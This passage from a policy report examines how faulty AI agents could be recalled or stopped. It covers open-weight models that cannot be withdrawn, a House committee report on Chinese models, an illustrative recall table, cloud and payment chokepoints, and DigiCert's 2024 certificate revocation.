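The provider of an open-weight model cannot shut down copies that people have already downloaded. It can delete the files from its website, but those people can still run the model offline and share copies, and nothing in the files lets the provider locate them. The provider could publish a corrected version and a warning, much as Cline's maintainers did, but each user would have to see the warning and act on it. Some users might prefer the faulty version, especially if the fault is that it helps with crimes.

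The model may also be hidden inside another product. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party investigated American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They reported on 20 November that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. Customers further down the supply chain may not know which model answers their questions. The committees looked at Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, and found that much of the use of such models is hard to track.

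The chairs of the two committees compare Chinese AI models to network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. According to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House* (Smalley, 2026), a story about the report on the news site The Record, removing Chinese models will take several years and cost taxpayers billions if they become established in the same way. The report itself estimates that replacing models derived from a Chinese one can take months.

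The chairs are concerned about dependence on China and want American companies to choose American models, so their forecast is partly an argument for that policy. But a safety recall of an American open-weight model would face the same practical difficulty. In one respect, it would be harder than removing Huawei's equipment, because an inspector can find a radio on a mobile phone tower, and the carrier can't replace a removed radio by copying a file.

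The report recommends an AI bill of materials, like the one that Hadfield and colleagues want for agents. Companies that want to comply could use it to check whether a recall affects them, but it would not help against someone who uses the model for attacks. The committees cite public reports that an attacker who breached several South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026 used an open-source hacking tool powered by a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. An attacker with a private copy of the model could keep using it regardless of what DeepSeek or any registry decided.

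The permanence of open-weight models also benefits honest users. If GPT-4o had been open-weight, the people who relied on it could have kept using it.

### The chain applied to 10,000 agents

The formula for a recall's success, which multiplies the shares registered, linked, treated and successfully repaired, gives a rough comparison of the three cases. Suppose that each has 10,000 agents with the same fault. All the inputs below are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for agents:

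| Kind of agent | Registered | Linked to a current holder | Given the remedy | Remedy works | Made safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted | 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.9 | 8,910 |
| Business deployment | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.626 | 0.9 | 4,056 |
| Open-weight | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.342 | 0.9 | 462 |

The treatment rate for business agents is NHTSA's repair rate for recalled vehicles aged four to nine years, which stands in for owners who respond slowly. The rate for open-weight agents is the repair rate for vehicles aged ten years or more, which stands in for owners who are hard to reach. Real rates could be higher, because replacing a file is easier than taking a car to a dealer, or lower, because many people who run a model at home may never read a recall notice.

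If the law required everyone to register open-weight agents and everyone complied, the recall would make 1,539 of them safe, less than a sixth, because the registry would have the wrong contact for half of them and most of the people reached would do nothing. If the contact details were also perfect, the number would rise to 3,078. For business agents, complete registration would add only about 450 to the 4,056, while raising the treatment rate to 0.99 would add more than 2,300. A regulator with a limited budget might therefore do better to help businesses migrate than to find the last unregistered agents.

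The table's figure of 8,910 for hosted agents is less certain than it looks, because they all receive the same correction. The average would also be 8,910 if there were a 90% chance of repairing 9,900 agents and a 10% chance that the whole recall failed and repaired none.

### Cloud companies, payment firms and other points of control

The formula counts only agents that somebody repairs through the registry. Other companies can stop an agent without having seen it in a registry, because it depends on their machines, money or customers.

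Cloud companies rent out the powerful computers that large models need, so they could stop some faulty agents, though not those running on somebody's laptop. In the open-weight example, 9,538 agents are still faulty after the recall. If 40% of them ran on rented machines, and cloud companies could find and stop half of those, they would stop about 1,900, four times as many as the recall made safe. These shares are also invented, and the second may be optimistic. To find a particular model, a cloud company would have to inspect its customers' files, which most customers would resent and some would prevent by encrypting them. A company could more realistically shut down a particular machine after a complaint, since it knows who pays for it.

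Payment firms already look for fraud and can block a single card within seconds. They could refuse payments from a suspended agent, or set a low spending limit for agents without a credential. These controls would work well against an agent like Marlow, whose mistakes cost money, but would do little about one that spreads lies or breaks into computers. Criminals can also avoid these controls by using cryptocurrency.

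App stores and model-sharing sites can remove a faulty agent from sale or download. This prevents new downloads from that source but leaves existing copies in place, unless the store can also disable apps remotely. If the model is open-weight, someone else has probably already uploaded a copy elsewhere.

The services that agents visit can also block them. In November 2026, The Record reported that United Airlines, citing cyber threats, would block customers from using AI agents. A ban on all agents is simple to announce, but it excludes harmless ones too. If United checked credentials that named each agent's release, it could refuse only agents running a recalled release. There is little evidence so far that services distinguish between agents in this way.

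These companies would also gain a lot of power over lawful agents. A payment firm that finds it cheaper to block an agent than to investigate a complaint could put a small provider out of business by mistake. The firm should at least have to give a reason and review the decision quickly.

### Stopping an agent that people rely on

Stopping an agent can itself cause harm, and those affected may go to court to prevent it. In July 2024, DigiCert, a large issuer of website certificates, discovered a flaw in how it had checked that customers controlled their web addresses. Industry rules required it to revoke the affected certificates within 24 hours. SecurityWeek's *DigiCert Revoking 83,000 Certificates of 6,800 Customers* puts the totals at 83,267 certificates and 6,807 subscribers.

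Many customers replaced their certificates in time, but DigiCert (2024) told its users that others, who ran critical infrastructure, could not do so without interrupting important services. Mozilla's *DigiCert*, a record of the incident on Mozilla's public bug tracker, gives the timeline. DigiCert notified customers late on 29 July. By the following evening, one customer, Alegeus Technologies, had obtained a court order prohibiting the revocation. Less than an hour later, DigiCert decided to allow delays of up to 120 hours. It set a final deadline of 3 August for all the certificates, whatever the customer's circumstances.

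DigiCert knew which certificates were affected and could revoke them all, so better identifiers would not have helped. Its customers had not prepared to replace a certificate within a day, although the rules had long allowed for such short notice. Businesses that depend on agents could be just as unprepared to lose one suddenly. A hospital that lets an agent assign beds needs staff who can still do it by hand, and it should practise switching the agent off before it has to.

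A company can often suspend only the dangerous part of an agent's work. Suppose Marlow saves the company $500 a day, $400 from comparing prices and $100 from paying invoices, and that a fault makes its payments lose $2,000 a day. Shutting Marlow down would prevent the loss but give up the $500. Withdrawing only its permission to pay would prevent the same loss and give up $100. This works only if price comparison doesn't have the same fault and Marlow has no other way to pay. If someone has stolen Marlow's key or the fault could be anywhere, the company has to stop everything and give up the full $500.
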